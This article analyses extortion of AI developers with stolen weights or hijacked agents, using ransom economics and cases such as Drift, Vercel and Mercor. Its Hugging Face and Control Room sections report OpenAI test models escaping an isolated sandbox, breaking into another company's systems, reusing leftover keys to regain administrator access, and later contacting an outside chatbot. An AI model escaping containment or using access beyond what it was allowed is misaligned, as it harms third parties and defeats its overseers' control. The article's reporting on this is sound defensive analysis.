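# Extortion of AI developers with stolen model weights or hijacked agents

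## What an extortionist can hold over an AI developer

An extortionist threatens to harm a victim unless the victim gives something up. Kidnappers do this, as do ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files until the victim pays for the key. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) can be extorted over the things any large business has to protect, such as customer records, staff emails and working computers. They also own models that are very expensive to build and that anyone with a copy can run, and they deploy AI systems that act inside other people's accounts. An outsider who steals a copy of a model or hijacks one of these systems can demand money or a change in the developer's conduct, such as the cancellation of a product. Anything the developer gives in response is a concession, and a developer that announces in advance that it will make none has a no-concessions policy.

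### Weights and agents

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine the model's output for a given input. Developers arrive at these numbers through long training. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Others keep the file on their own servers and let customers send requests to it, so the developer can refuse some requests, watch for misuse and cut a customer off.

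A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model, given enough computing hardware, and can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. RAND, an American research institute, described weights in 2024 as "the crown jewels of an AI organization's work". In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) treat weight theft separately from sabotage and misuse within the company, because theft takes the model out of the developer's control entirely. According to Bengio and colleagues, nobody had publicly confirmed such a theft as of December 2025.

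An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by using software, accounts and data on someone's behalf. It might answer a firm's email, edit its code or update its sales database. It needs credentials, often access tokens, which let one program act inside another without a password. An agent is hijacked when an outsider takes over its instructions, credentials or access. The outsider's gain depends mostly on the agent's permissions. Delaney and colleagues note that the models developers use internally often have access to training infrastructure, security controls, proprietary code and the weights themselves. A hijacked agent inside a developer could therefore give an extortionist leverage directly, as well as a route to the weights.

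Extortion of AI developers is different from three problems with similar names. First, criminals use AI to extort people who have nothing to do with AI. Daily Hodl's *Criminal Tapped AI Model To Steal Healthcare Details* (2025) describes a case, disclosed in August 2025 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in which a thief used Claude to steal personal data and demanded more than $500,000. Second, models have blackmailed people in laboratory tests, where the model itself makes the threat and the situation is invented. Third, a competitor can copy much of a model's behaviour without taking its weights, by querying it many times and training another model on the answers, a method known as distillation.

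### Disclosure, denial and public harm

An extortionist can make a disclosure threat, which is a threat to publish or sell something confidential. For an AI developer, that might be the weights, unreleased research or customers' conversations with a chatbot. Berlin faced such a threat in 2026. In August its mayor, Kai Wegner, announced that hackers had stolen data from the state's network and were blackmailing the state, which would not comply. A gang called Rhysida claimed the attack. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *Berlin says it won't pay ransom after hackers steal government data* that the gang said it held 5.79 terabytes of data, including 46,500 contracts and classified information, and advertised it for auction from 30 bitcoin, about $2.3 million. Berlin confirmed the theft and the demand, but not the gang's account of what it held.

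In a denial threat, the extortionist threatens to lock or destroy something so that its owner can't use it. The University of Calgary paid a ransomware gang $20,000 and got its files back, which *To pay or not* (Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright, 2019) gives as an example of a ransom that worked. Weights are poorly suited to this kind of threat because thieves usually copy them and leave the original in place, and a developer that keeps separate backups can restore a deleted file. Hijacked agents are better suited to it, because an agent with permission to change or erase a customer's live systems can do damage that takes days to undo even where backups exist.

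An extortionist can also threaten public harm, which would mainly affect third parties. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a small set of cybersecurity partners. According to Delaney and colleagues, it did so because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself, so broad availability would speed up attacks on major operating systems and browsers. Suppose somebody had copied the model's weights and threatened to post them online. The people harmed would be users of the vulnerable software, most of whom have no dealings with Anthropic. The company would have to decide whether to pay to protect strangers, and governments would have a strong interest in that decision.

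One theft can support several threats at once. A frontier model's weights are a trade secret and may also be a danger to the public, so the thief can threaten whichever harm the developer seems to fear most. Ransomware gangs began combining threats some years ago. Li and Liao (2021), in *Game Theory of Data-selling Ransomware*, call the original scheme of locking files "ransomware 1.0", the version with an added threat to leak them "1.5", and a version in which the gang also sells what it took "2.0". Backups let a victim recover locked files but do very little against the threat of a leak or sale.

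Coveware, a firm that handles extortion cases for victims, thinks gangs may go back to locking files because data theft alone no longer earns them enough, according to SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Groups May Pivot Back to Encryption as Data Theft Tactics Falter*. One plausible reason theft earns too little is that victims who pay over stolen data get so little for their money.

### Why stolen weights are unlike a hostage

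A victim who pays an extortionist to delete stolen data cannot check that it was deleted, whereas one who pays to unlock a file can try the key. The insurer Resilience drew this contrast in claims data covered by Muncaster (2026) in *Extortion-Only Attacks Increase, With Data Theft Dominating Ransomware*. Paying a ransom for a kidnapped person is roughly like paying for a key, because the family can see that the person has been released, and the kidnapper then has nothing left to threaten with, short of a second kidnapping.

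A thief who "returns" a copy of stolen model weights gives the developer nothing, because the developer still has the original and the thief may have kept any number of other copies. The thief can easily prove possession of the weights, for instance by sending part of the file, but cannot prove that they no longer have a copy.

In May 2026, Instructure, the company behind the Canvas teaching platform, reached an agreement with ShinyHunters, a hacking group that had stolen its data and threatened to leak it. The group said the records covered nearly 9,000 schools and 275 million people. Instructure did not disclose whether it paid. It announced that the data "was returned to us" and that it had received "shred logs" confirming that the data had been destroyed, according to DW, the German broadcaster. It also assured customers that nobody would extort them over the incident. But even a genuine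 deletion log covers only the copies that somebody chose to delete, and OPB's *Deal reached with hackers to delete data* (2026) reports that the company admitted there was no way to be sure the data was gone for good.

Experience with other gangs gives little reason to trust a promise to delete stolen data. When police broke into the LockBit gang's operation, they found evidence that criminals often keep data after the victim has paid, as SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026) notes. Other criminals may also be involved, and the negotiating gang's promise does not bind them, even if it is honest. In June 2026 a new group, Icarus, stole millions of sales and contact records from the software company Klue and its customers. Veeam's *Adverse Cyber Extortion Outcomes Happen More Often Than Victims Are Told* describes how a separate criminal party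 came to light after somebody had reportedly paid for deletion. Veeam's *Cyber Extortion Review* advises victims to treat stolen data as permanently lost, on the ground that no payment has ever produced deletion that anyone could verify.

The thief of a frontier model would have less reason to protect a reputation for keeping promises than a gang that extorts many victims. Such a gang has a reason to keep its word because future victims will ask what happened to earlier ones. Li and Liao find that a gang whose only income is ransom earns most by always leaking the data of victims who refuse to pay and never leaking the data of those who pay. If the gang can also sell what it stole, this policy is not necessarily the most profitable. A model thief has only a handful of possible victims, and after one successful theft may never need another victim's trust.

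Weights are in one respect worse to lose than customer records, because they stay usable once published, whereas a bank can cancel a card number and a firm can change its passwords. Bengio and colleagues, writing about models that developers release on purpose, observe that hosting sites can take a file down but cannot reach the copies people have already stored, and that the developer cannot make those people install a correction. The same would be true after a leak. Bengio and colleagues also estimated in February 2026 that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best openly published ones, so the commercial value of stolen weights probably fades within a year or two, which limits the time a thief has to profit from them.

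### When an attack pays

Economists who study ransomware usually start from the attacker's accounts. In *To pay or not*, as in *Should the Ransomware be Paid?* (2020), the criminal attacks only if the expected gain exceeds the cost. Reduced to its simplest form, an attack pays when

q·R + V > c

where q is the chance that the victim pays, R is the ransom, V is the outside value and c is the cost of the attack, including the punishment the attacker expects on average. Outside value means what the stolen thing is worth to the thief if the victim never pays, whether through resale, through the thief's own use of it or through publicity.

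Someone who steals a painting must choose between selling it back to the museum and selling it to a private collector, so the expected gain is q·R + (1 − q)·V. Someone who steals a file can copy it, collect the ransom and still sell it, which is why the condition includes V at its full value. In Li and Liao's equations, too, an attacker who has already collected the ransom still sells the data whenever the price exceeds the trouble of selling.

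In a hypothetical case, a thief considers an attack that would cost $4 million and plans to demand $20 million.

| Chance of payment (q) | Outside value (V) | Expected gain (q·R + V) | Cost (c) | Does the attack pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $3m | $8m | $4m | Yes |
| 0 | $3m | $3m | $4m | No |
| 0.25 | $50m | $55m | $4m | Yes |
| 0 | $50m | $50m | $4m | Yes |

A one-in-four chance of payment is close to the recent average for extortion in general, which Veeam put at 24% for 2025, down from 77% in 2019. Those victims were ordinary organisations, however, and AI developers may behave differently.

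If the outside value is $3 million, a thief stays away whenever the chance of payment is below 5%, since 0.05 × $20 million is exactly the $1 million that the thief is short. *Winning the Ransomware Lottery* (2021) did a similar calculation with estimates of real ransoms and attack costs, and put the break-even point between about 2.5% and 4.6%. Where attacks are cheap, nearly every victim has to refuse before the business stops making money, so a few that pay can keep everyone at risk.

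If a thief can get $50 million for the weights elsewhere, the developer's ransom policy does not affect whether the theft happens. Li and Liao reach the same result for stolen data in general, finding that a policy of never paying can make attacks that only lock files unprofitable but does not remove the incentive to steal data when the attacker has a buyer. Refusing to pay may still prevent the extortion attempt, though not the theft. A thief who knows that a demand will fail has little reason to send one, particularly as it would alert the developer to the theft.

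Much therefore depends on V, which is hard to estimate for weights. Training cost is a poor guide, because a thief gains only what a buyer will pay or what the thief can do with the model. Asking prices are not much better; Rhysida's 30 bitcoin for the Berlin data was an opening bid in an auction. Selling access openly would be risky because, as Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a developer could train a model to react to a secret phrase and then use that phrase to recognise the model on someone else's service. That leaves private sales and the thief's own use, and states are best placed for both. I read the condition as putting a lone criminal nearer to the $3 million row and a state, or a criminal with a state as customer, nearer to the $50 million row.

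The thief's choice of ransom is also constrained. *Should the Ransomware be Paid?* treats the chance of payment as falling, eventually to zero, as the demand grows. If the thief in the example asked for $60 million and the chance of payment dropped to 5%, the expected ransom would fall from $5 million to $3 million.

The condition assumes that the attack succeeds, so it leaves out the effect of security measures. If only half of all attempts succeeded, the expected gain in the first row of the table would fall to $4 million and the attack would become unprofitable. In the last row, the success rate would have to fall below 8% for that to happen. Cartwright and colleagues add that when a failed attempt costs the criminal almost nothing, as with mass emails, defences must be close to perfect to deter anyone. Trying to steal a frontier developer's weights presumably costs much more.

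### Where the condition fails

The condition assumes that the attacker is well informed, believes what the victim says and wants money. In *Terrorism & game theory*, Sandler and Arce (2003) list much the same assumptions behind the claim that governments can stop hostage-taking by refusing to negotiate, and they consider each one suspect in practice.

Attackers may not know the policy. The q in the condition is the attacker's guess, so a firm resolution kept in a confidential response plan deters nobody. Attackers also base their guess on what earlier victims did, including victims at other companies. Cartwright and colleagues see a weakness here that affects companies more than governments. A government that faces hostage-takers repeatedly benefits from its own refusals, whereas a company that refuses a ransom bears the whole loss while most of the benefit goes to others.

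Extortionists may know that a developer has a policy of refusing to negotiate and still not believe it. Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, asked when a government would want to commit in advance to not negotiating. They pointed out that this pledge is easy to make before an attack but may be very hard to keep afterwards if the hostage is important enough. In the one-off game that Cartwright and colleagues analyse, a victim whose files are worth more than the ransom will pay, so a threat to refuse is not credible. A pledge becomes believable when breaking it would hurt the victim, for example through a legal penalty or the loss of a reputation that deters later attacks. Any pledge would be hardest to keep against a threat of public harm, since the directors who kept it would be accepting a risk to people who had no say.

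Some attackers do not want money. A group that opposes a developer might demand that it withdraw a model, and might consider the publicity a success even if the developer refused. V can include such gains, but nobody outside the group can estimate their value, and a refusal does not eliminate them. A state that wants the weights for its own laboratories has no reason to make a demand.

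## The Drift chat agent, Vercel and the threat from hijacked agents

In August 2025 thieves used the access held by Drift, an AI chat agent, to copy data from hundreds of companies. Businesses put Drift on their websites to talk to visitors and pass likely buyers to sales staff. Its owner, the American software company Salesloft, had connected it to customers' accounts at Salesforce, which sells software for keeping customer records.

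### The theft through Drift

Security Affairs' *Hackers breached Salesloft's GitHub in March* reprinted the findings of Mandiant, the security firm Salesloft hired to investigate. From March to June 2025, an intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and downloaded material from it. The intruder then entered Drift's cloud account and took the tokens that gave Drift access to customers' other software.

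Between 8 August and at least 18 August, the thieves used those tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, judged that the thieves mainly wanted credentials, because they searched the copied records for passwords and keys to other cloud services. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. Mitchell (2025), in *The SalesLoft Drift Chatbot Is Set to Go Offline*, named Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler, which all sell security products, among the victims.

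Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. Salesloft then believed that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August, more than a week after the main revocation, Google confirmed that the thieves had also used Drift's email tokens to read a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and it advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens connected to the product as stolen.

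The thieves sent their own queries to Salesforce, using tokens that identified them as Drift, so they did not need the chatbot itself. Drift was a hijacked agent in the sense that outsiders had taken over its access, but there is no sign that they changed what it told visitors.

### Thirty-nine companies and a demand on Salesforce

In early October 2025 a group calling itself Scattered LAPSUS$ Hunters, apparently a merger of ShinyHunters and two other gangs, opened a leak site. The group listed 39 companies there, including Toyota, FedEx and IKEA, and gave them until 10 October to start negotiating. Instructure, the teaching-software company that reached an agreement with ShinyHunters in May 2026, was already on this list.

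The data on the site seems to have come mostly from a different campaign. In this voice phishing campaign, which began in May 2025, callers posing as IT staff talked employees into connecting a malicious program to their company's Salesforce account. Researchers at the security firm Sophos told Cybersecurity Dive that the 39 listings were linked to those calls. The group claimed to have data on another 760 organisations from the Drift theft and planned to post that data separately. Google tracked the two campaigns under different labels.

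Some of the data listed on the site may have come from neither campaign. Krebs on Security (2025) gives the site's earliest breach date as May 2025, which fits the phone campaign, but Help Net Security's *Hackers launch data leak site to extort 39 victims, or Salesforce* (2025) gives April 2024, a year before the known calls began. Salesforce said the claims related to "past or unsubstantiated incidents".

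The group demanded payment from Salesforce as well as the 39 companies. "Nobody else will have to pay us, if you pay, Salesforce, Inc.," it wrote, according to Krebs on Security. If Salesforce refused, the group threatened to help the law firms suing the company by releasing documents that supposedly showed how little Salesforce had done to prevent the thefts. The group also offered its Telegram followers $10 in bitcoin each to email executives of the listed companies and urge them to pay.

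Salesforce told its customers on 7 October that it "will not engage, negotiate with, or pay any extortion demand". After the deadline the group published data from six of the 39 companies, including Qantas and Vietnam Airlines. This does not show whether any of the other 33 had paid.

The group had almost nothing to lose by also making a demand of Salesforce, because it could still pursue the 39 listed companies after Salesforce refused. If it wanted $1 million from each company and a quarter of them paid, about the average payment rate in 2025, it would collect just under $10 million after 39 separate negotiations. A single demand for $20 million from Salesforce would have about the same expected value if the chance of payment were about one in two.

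Salesforce also had more to lose than any one of the companies on the list. Each of them was worried about its own records, but Salesforce faced lawsuits and might lose customers who were not on the list. An extortionist could reasonably expect Salesforce to pay more than an individual victim would.

But Salesforce also had stronger reasons to refuse. If it had paid, anyone who tricked an employee at any of its customers could have demanded money from it. A platform with thousands of customers is less like an ordinary company than like the government that Cartwright and colleagues describe, which gains from its own refusals. Payment would also have been hard to reconcile with Salesforce's insistence that its own technology had not failed.

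An AI developer whose agent works for many businesses could face the same kind of demand. The thief would steal the customers' data and ask the developer to pay on behalf of all of them. The thief may not care much whether the developer was at fault, as long as customers are likely to blame it.

### Vercel and the AI tool of one employee

Vercel, an American company that hosts websites and other software for developers, suffered a smaller theft in April 2026. According to Vercel (2026), the theft started at Context.ai, the maker of an AI tool that a Vercel employee used. The attacker used the tool to take over the employee's Google account, got into the employee's Vercel account from there, and then read settings that customers had stored with Vercel. Such settings can include passwords and keys to customers' databases. Vercel said that the theft affected a limited number of customers and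 that the software packages it publishes had not been altered.

Context.ai missed a chance to stop the attack earlier. According to a timeline by the security company Securonix (2026), Context.ai noticed an intruder in its cloud systems in March and blocked them, but did not yet realise that the intruder had taken tokens. Blocking the intruder did not disable the stolen tokens. Vercel disclosed the breach on 19 April.

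On the day of Vercel's disclosure, someone using the name ShinyHunters advertised Vercel data on a criminal forum, reportedly asking for a $2 million ransom. Members of ShinyHunters reportedly denied involvement. Vercel does not mention a demand in its statement, so neither the sum nor the identity of the person asking for it is officially confirmed. It is easy to use another extortionist's name, so a victim considering payment needs proof that the person demanding it has the data.

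The danger continued after the attacker had lost access, because a stolen password could still open the system it belonged to. Vercel warned customers that deleting their projects, or even their whole account, would not be enough. They had to change the passwords and keys first. Vercel declared the incident closed on 16 October, almost six months after disclosing it.

### An attacker who still controls the agents

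The group behind the leak site threatened to publish data it had already copied. An extortionist who still controlled a developer's agents could instead threaten to keep harming the developer's customers until someone paid. No such case has been confirmed, so the figures below are invented.

Suppose a developer's agent handles orders and refunds for 400 online shops. An attacker finds a way to give the agent instructions, and proves it by making ten shops issue a one-cent refund in the same minute. The attacker demands $5 million and threatens to make the agent send false refunds and mix up orders if the developer doesn't pay. This would cost each shop $2,000 an hour, or $800,000 an hour in all. The developer can shut the agent down, but would need two days to find and close the attacker's way in. During those two days each shop would lose $500 an hour, for a total of $9.6 million across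 all the shops.

The ransom looks cheaper than the shutdown. However, a developer that pays still has to assume that the attacker can get back in, because it cannot check a promise to leave. It has to shut the agents down and repair the system anyway, so the $9.6 million is lost in both cases. Payment only prevents the damage that the attacker would have done before the developer cut off their access. It is worthwhile only if

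p·h·t > R

where p is the chance that the attacker keeps the promise, h is the damage per hour, t is the number of hours until the developer cuts the attacker off, and R is the ransom.

If the attacker is certain to keep the promise, the developer in the example should consider paying only if it needs more than 6.25 hours to cut off access. If there is only a 50% chance that the attacker will keep it, the threshold rises to 12.5 hours. A developer that could cut off access in 35 seconds would suffer about $7,800 in damage, so paying $5 million would make no sense.

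A developer might also pay to delay the shutdown until a better time, since a shop would much rather lose its agent on a quiet night than during a holiday sale. But the attacker would remain in the system until then.

The condition assumes that damage builds up by the hour, which would be wrong if an attacker could erase all the shops' records in a minute. That attacker could carry out the threat at the first sign of a shutdown. The developer would have to remove all access at once, since cutting off only a few agents would warn the attacker. The shops' losses would depend largely on their backups.

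Once the attacker's access is gone, some of the leverage goes with it.

| What the attacker can do | Before revocation | After revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Act in customers' accounts as the agent | Yes | No, unless another way in remains |
| Copy new data | Yes | No |
| Publish or sell data already copied | Yes | Yes |
| Use passwords found in the copied data | Yes | Yes, until their owners change them |

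A developer can revoke stolen tokens without the attacker's cooperation, but it cannot take back what the attacker has already copied. In the Drift case, the tokens stopped working on 20 August, but in October the group was still threatening to extort the companies whose data it said it had taken using the tokens.

This difference probably helps explain why extortionists have preferred data to live control. A developer that receives a demand learns that somebody is inside its system, and any proof of control helps it find out where. The Drift thieves had working tokens for at least ten days and used them to copy records. A thief who waits until the copying is finished loses little when the victim revokes the tokens.

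### How long it took to identify the agents at Hugging Face

The length of t in a real emergency is hard to know in advance. In the best-documented case, which involved no extortionist, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing models and datasets, in July 2026. OpenAI had given the models cybersecurity exercises in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The models got out and searched for material that would help them solve the exercises. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

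| Date (July 2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | The agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 | A monitoring alert at OpenAI starts an investigation |
| 20 | OpenAI finds the connection, informs Hugging Face and begins containment |
| 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 23 | OpenAI reports all work by the models' family shut down |
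| 29 | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version |

Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion within days. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI to review more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours, work that would usually have taken days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters rejected the attack records. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on its own computers. A company facing extortion could lose time in the same way if it had not prepared a model to analyze such records.

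Even then, Hugging Face did not know whose agents it was dealing with. OpenAI could have stopped them, but did not realise its agents were responsible until 20 July, nine days after the break-in began. The two companies made the connection by comparing evidence. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation.

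OpenAI had missed earlier signs. An internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission around 26 May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity in the research environment, but on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the test. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

An extortion victim would learn of the problem from the demand, so the delay in noticing would matter less. The victim would still need time to identify the agents and find every copy. After making the connection, OpenAI took another nine days to shut down the last version it found, although it began blocking internet access and removing the agents' accounts on the first of those days.

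A false claim could add to the delay. For five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, the public knew about the intrusion but not who had caused it. Anyone could have written to the company, claimed responsibility and asked for money. Hugging Face would have had to work out whether the writer controlled anything while the real cause was still unknown.

The incident also shows how revoking credentials can fail. On 5 July OpenAI took a compromised internal service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and a day later agents used a different flaw to get back on the internet. On 19 July agents based on another model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. A developer that revokes the credentials it knows about can still be threatened by someone who holds others.

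### Halting a model within 35 seconds

OpenAI changed its controls after the incident. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the company's safeguards from training to public release. One is a central system called Control Room, which can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt a job. If Control Room fails, output from the most capable research models also stops, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

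The halt takes effect where OpenAI's servers produce the model's output, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop button into a particular program. The remaining 35-second delay occurs because the servers temporarily store permission to keep running, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), and OpenAI is trying to bring it closer to zero.

Those 35 seconds begin when somebody decides to stop the job, and hours can pass before that. On 20 September 2026, a research model used a gap in its network restrictions to contact an outside chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).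 In the example of the 400 shops, two and a half hours would mean $2 million in damage. That is less than the ransom, but during the emergency the developer would not know how long it was going to last. Deciding in advance who may order a shutdown would save some of that time.

The system described in OpenAI's *Control Room* covers work on the company's research systems, so the 35-second figure doesn't measure how fast OpenAI could stop agents working for its customers. OpenAI could presumably build something similar for agents that depend on its own servers, but a developer that has published a model's weights doesn't have that option.

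Halting a model also doesn't revoke stolen tokens. If Salesloft had switched off the Drift chatbot on 8 August but left its tokens active, the thieves could have kept copying records with their own software. At Hugging Face the models were doing the damage, so halting them would have helped, but the credentials they had collected would still have worked for anyone who got a copy. A developer facing a live-control threat needs to both stop the model and revoke its access.

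Several parties may be able to cut off a hijacked agent's access. In the Drift case, Salesforce helped revoke the tokens and removed the app from its marketplace, while Google switched off the connection between Drift and its email service. Neither had to wait for Salesloft to repair its product. If a developer hesitated over a ransom demand, the platforms its agents work in could still cut the agents off, which limits what an extortionist can expect to gain by pressuring the developer alone.

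The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026, would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security orders it, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. This could make threats of continuing harm less useful against those developers.

### What customers lose in a shutdown

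Taking a hijacked agent offline can disrupt the businesses that depend on it. On 2 September 2025, Salesloft announced that it would take Drift offline and told customers that the chatbot on their websites would be unavailable, according to The Hacker News' *Salesloft Takes Drift Offline After OAuth Token Theft Hits Hundreds of Organizations* (2025). Salesloft shut Drift down on 5 September, more than two weeks after the tokens were revoked. Expertise AI, a competitor, puts the outage at ten days in *Drift is sunsetting its chatbot* and complains that customers heard little during it.

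The breach also hurt Salesloft, which had announced a merger with a rival, Clari, two weeks before the news came out. Forrester's *The Implications Of Salesloft’s Drift Data Breach* called the incident a business crisis that affected both the merger and the company's reputation. In March 2026 Clari and Salesloft announced that they would gradually retire Drift, according to Kayako, another software vendor. The breach may have contributed to that decision, but the product had other problems, and Expertise AI mentions slow development and reduced customer support in the years before.

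A website that loses its sales chatbot can show visitors a contact form instead. Losing an agent would be much more serious for a clinic that uses it to book urgent appointments, or a business that uses it to pay suppliers, particularly if the employees who used to do the work have left. An extortionist who hijacked such an agent would have more leverage over its developer, because the developer would hesitate longer before shutting it down and the attacker could do harm in the meantime.

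Instead of shutting down completely, a developer could let a hijacked agent read records but not change them, or cut off the affected customers first. These partial measures keep more of the service running, but they only work if the developer knows what the attacker controls. In the Drift case, the first estimate of the intrusion's extent was too narrow. An attacker can also use an agent with read-only access to copy records. A developer that is unsure how far an intrusion extends has good reason to revoke all access and restore it one customer at a time.

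It is easier for a developer to shut down a hijacked agent when customers can do without it for a few days. A shop that can issue refunds manually loses less in an outage, so the developer has less reason to delay the shutdown.

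## Four thefts of 2026: Mercor, Mistral, Grafana and Novo Nordisk

In 2026 thieves stole confidential material from Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers; Mistral, a French AI developer; Grafana, which makes software for monitoring computer systems; and Novo Nordisk, a Danish drugmaker. Mercor reportedly paid its extortionists, while Grafana and Novo Nordisk refused. Somebody offered Mistral's code for sale at roughly $25,000.

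### How thieves reached Mercor

Three school friends founded Mercor in 2023, and investors valued it at $10 billion in October 2025. The company recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other specialists to produce data that AI developers use to refine their models. A specialist might write an ideal answer to a legal question, judge which of two answers is better, or set criteria for grading answers. Mercor's customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, so it holds confidential material from competing companies.

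The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) traces the breach to a criminal group called TeamPCP. By tampering with Trivy, a widely used security scanner, the group obtained the credentials of a maintainer of LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI services. It then published two altered versions of LiteLLM that collected passwords and keys from computers that installed them. The altered versions stayed online for about 40 minutes, but programmers download the library millions of times a day.

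Mercor confirmed in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), sent in June to the people affected, that the altered software had let an intruder into some of its systems between 24 and 30 March, and that the intruder had downloaded data. The Next Web dates the altered versions to 27 March, which can't be right if the intruder was already inside on the 24th. The earlier date also fits *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026), which reports that LiteLLM's makers stopped releasing new versions on 25 March.

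Lapsus$, an extortion group, listed Mercor on its leak site and put the data up for auction. It claimed to have about four terabytes: 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte database, and roughly three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. The samples it posted appeared to include internal messages and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Mercor did not answer Nolan's questions about these claims.

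How Lapsus$ got the data is uncertain. Flare's *Supply Chain Ransomware* concludes, with moderate confidence, that TeamPCP breaks into companies and leaves the extortion and selling to partners, with Lapsus$ acting as a broker of stolen data. Flare, a security vendor, bases this conclusion partly on the Mercor case itself.

The four-terabyte theft that Lapsus$ claimed is possible, though Mercor's notice gives no figure. *Anatomy of Mercor's Data Breach*, an anonymous analysis of leaked samples, disputes the official account, arguing that nobody could copy that much in 40 minutes. But that limit applied only to installing the altered library. Passwords collected in that time would have kept working until Mercor changed them, and copying four terabytes over six days takes about eight megabytes a second, which is unremarkable for a cloud server.

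The number of people affected is also unsettled. The first lawsuit put it at more than 40,000. According to teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*, Mercor found no evidence of fraud and found that "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information exposed. Both can be true, since 40,000 is less than 1% of five million.

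### Who says that Mercor paid

The evidence for a payment is thin. *AISN #71*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, attributes the news to one unnamed person familiar with the situation. It gives no amount and adds that the hackers might release or sell the data anyway. The other account comes from the extortionists, Lapsus$, who directly confirmed both the negotiations and the payment, according to *Anatomy of Mercor's Data Breach*.

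The only circumstantial evidence is that the auction listing vanished from the group's site. Hackread's *AI Firm Mercor Confirms Breach as Hackers Claim 4TB of Stolen Data* took this to mean either that the group had found a buyer or that Mercor was in talks to stop the sale, but stressed that neither was confirmed. Mercor's notice doesn't mention a ransom, but a letter telling people how to protect their identity wouldn't necessarily mention one.

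Lapsus$ had a reason to say that Mercor had paid even if it was false, because other victims are more likely to pay if they think everybody does. The unnamed person's account may be better evidence, but CAIS does not explain how that person knew. A payment is plausible but not established.

*Anatomy of Mercor's Data Breach* draws on two small files that Lapsus$ made public, reportedly after the payment. The files held example rows from more than 250 database tables, including bank details, records of identity checks and, according to the paper, answers from Apple models that Apple had not yet released. The paper also reports that Lapsus$ was offering the complete data to private bidders. If Mercor had paid by then, the payment had achieved little beyond the removal of a web page.

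Nobody has publicly confirmed that the complete data changed hands. SOCRadar's *Ransomware Intelligence* (2026), an automated tracker of extortion groups, marks Mercor's data as leaked in an entry dated 31 May. That label may refer only to the samples.

In July 2026 Lapsus$ announced that it was disbanding and published a mocking farewell to the intelligence services that had hunted it, according to Lenta.ru's *Группировка Lapsus$* (2026). A gang that is disbanding no longer needs a reputation for keeping promises, so Lapsus$ had less reason to keep any it had made to Mercor. Its former members may still have the files, and so may TeamPCP. Instructure, which TechNadu reports paid ShinyHunters, also could not check whether the gang kept its promise.

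### What payment could not undo

Mercor was already losing business before anybody reported a payment. Meta suspended its work with the company indefinitely within days of the breach becoming public, and later ended it, after what it described as a security review. A promise to delete the stolen data would have been of little use to Meta, which had to assume that strangers had details of how it trains its models. OpenAI also investigated whether its data had leaked but kept its projects with Mercor running, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*.

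The first class action was filed in a California court on 1 April, a day after Mercor confirmed the incident. By late April there were at least seven. Some of the complaints concerned Mercor's practices more than the theft. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* lists allegations that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the results with clients, and that it used recorded job interviews to train AI models. Mercor denies the allegations and calls them speculative.

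An extortionist may threaten to expose a company's conduct as well as its secrets, but the breach itself brought Mercor scrutiny before Lapsus$ could threaten it. Paying a ransom would not have stopped contractors from suing once they knew their data had been stolen. Mercor also had to notify them and offer two years of free credit monitoring.

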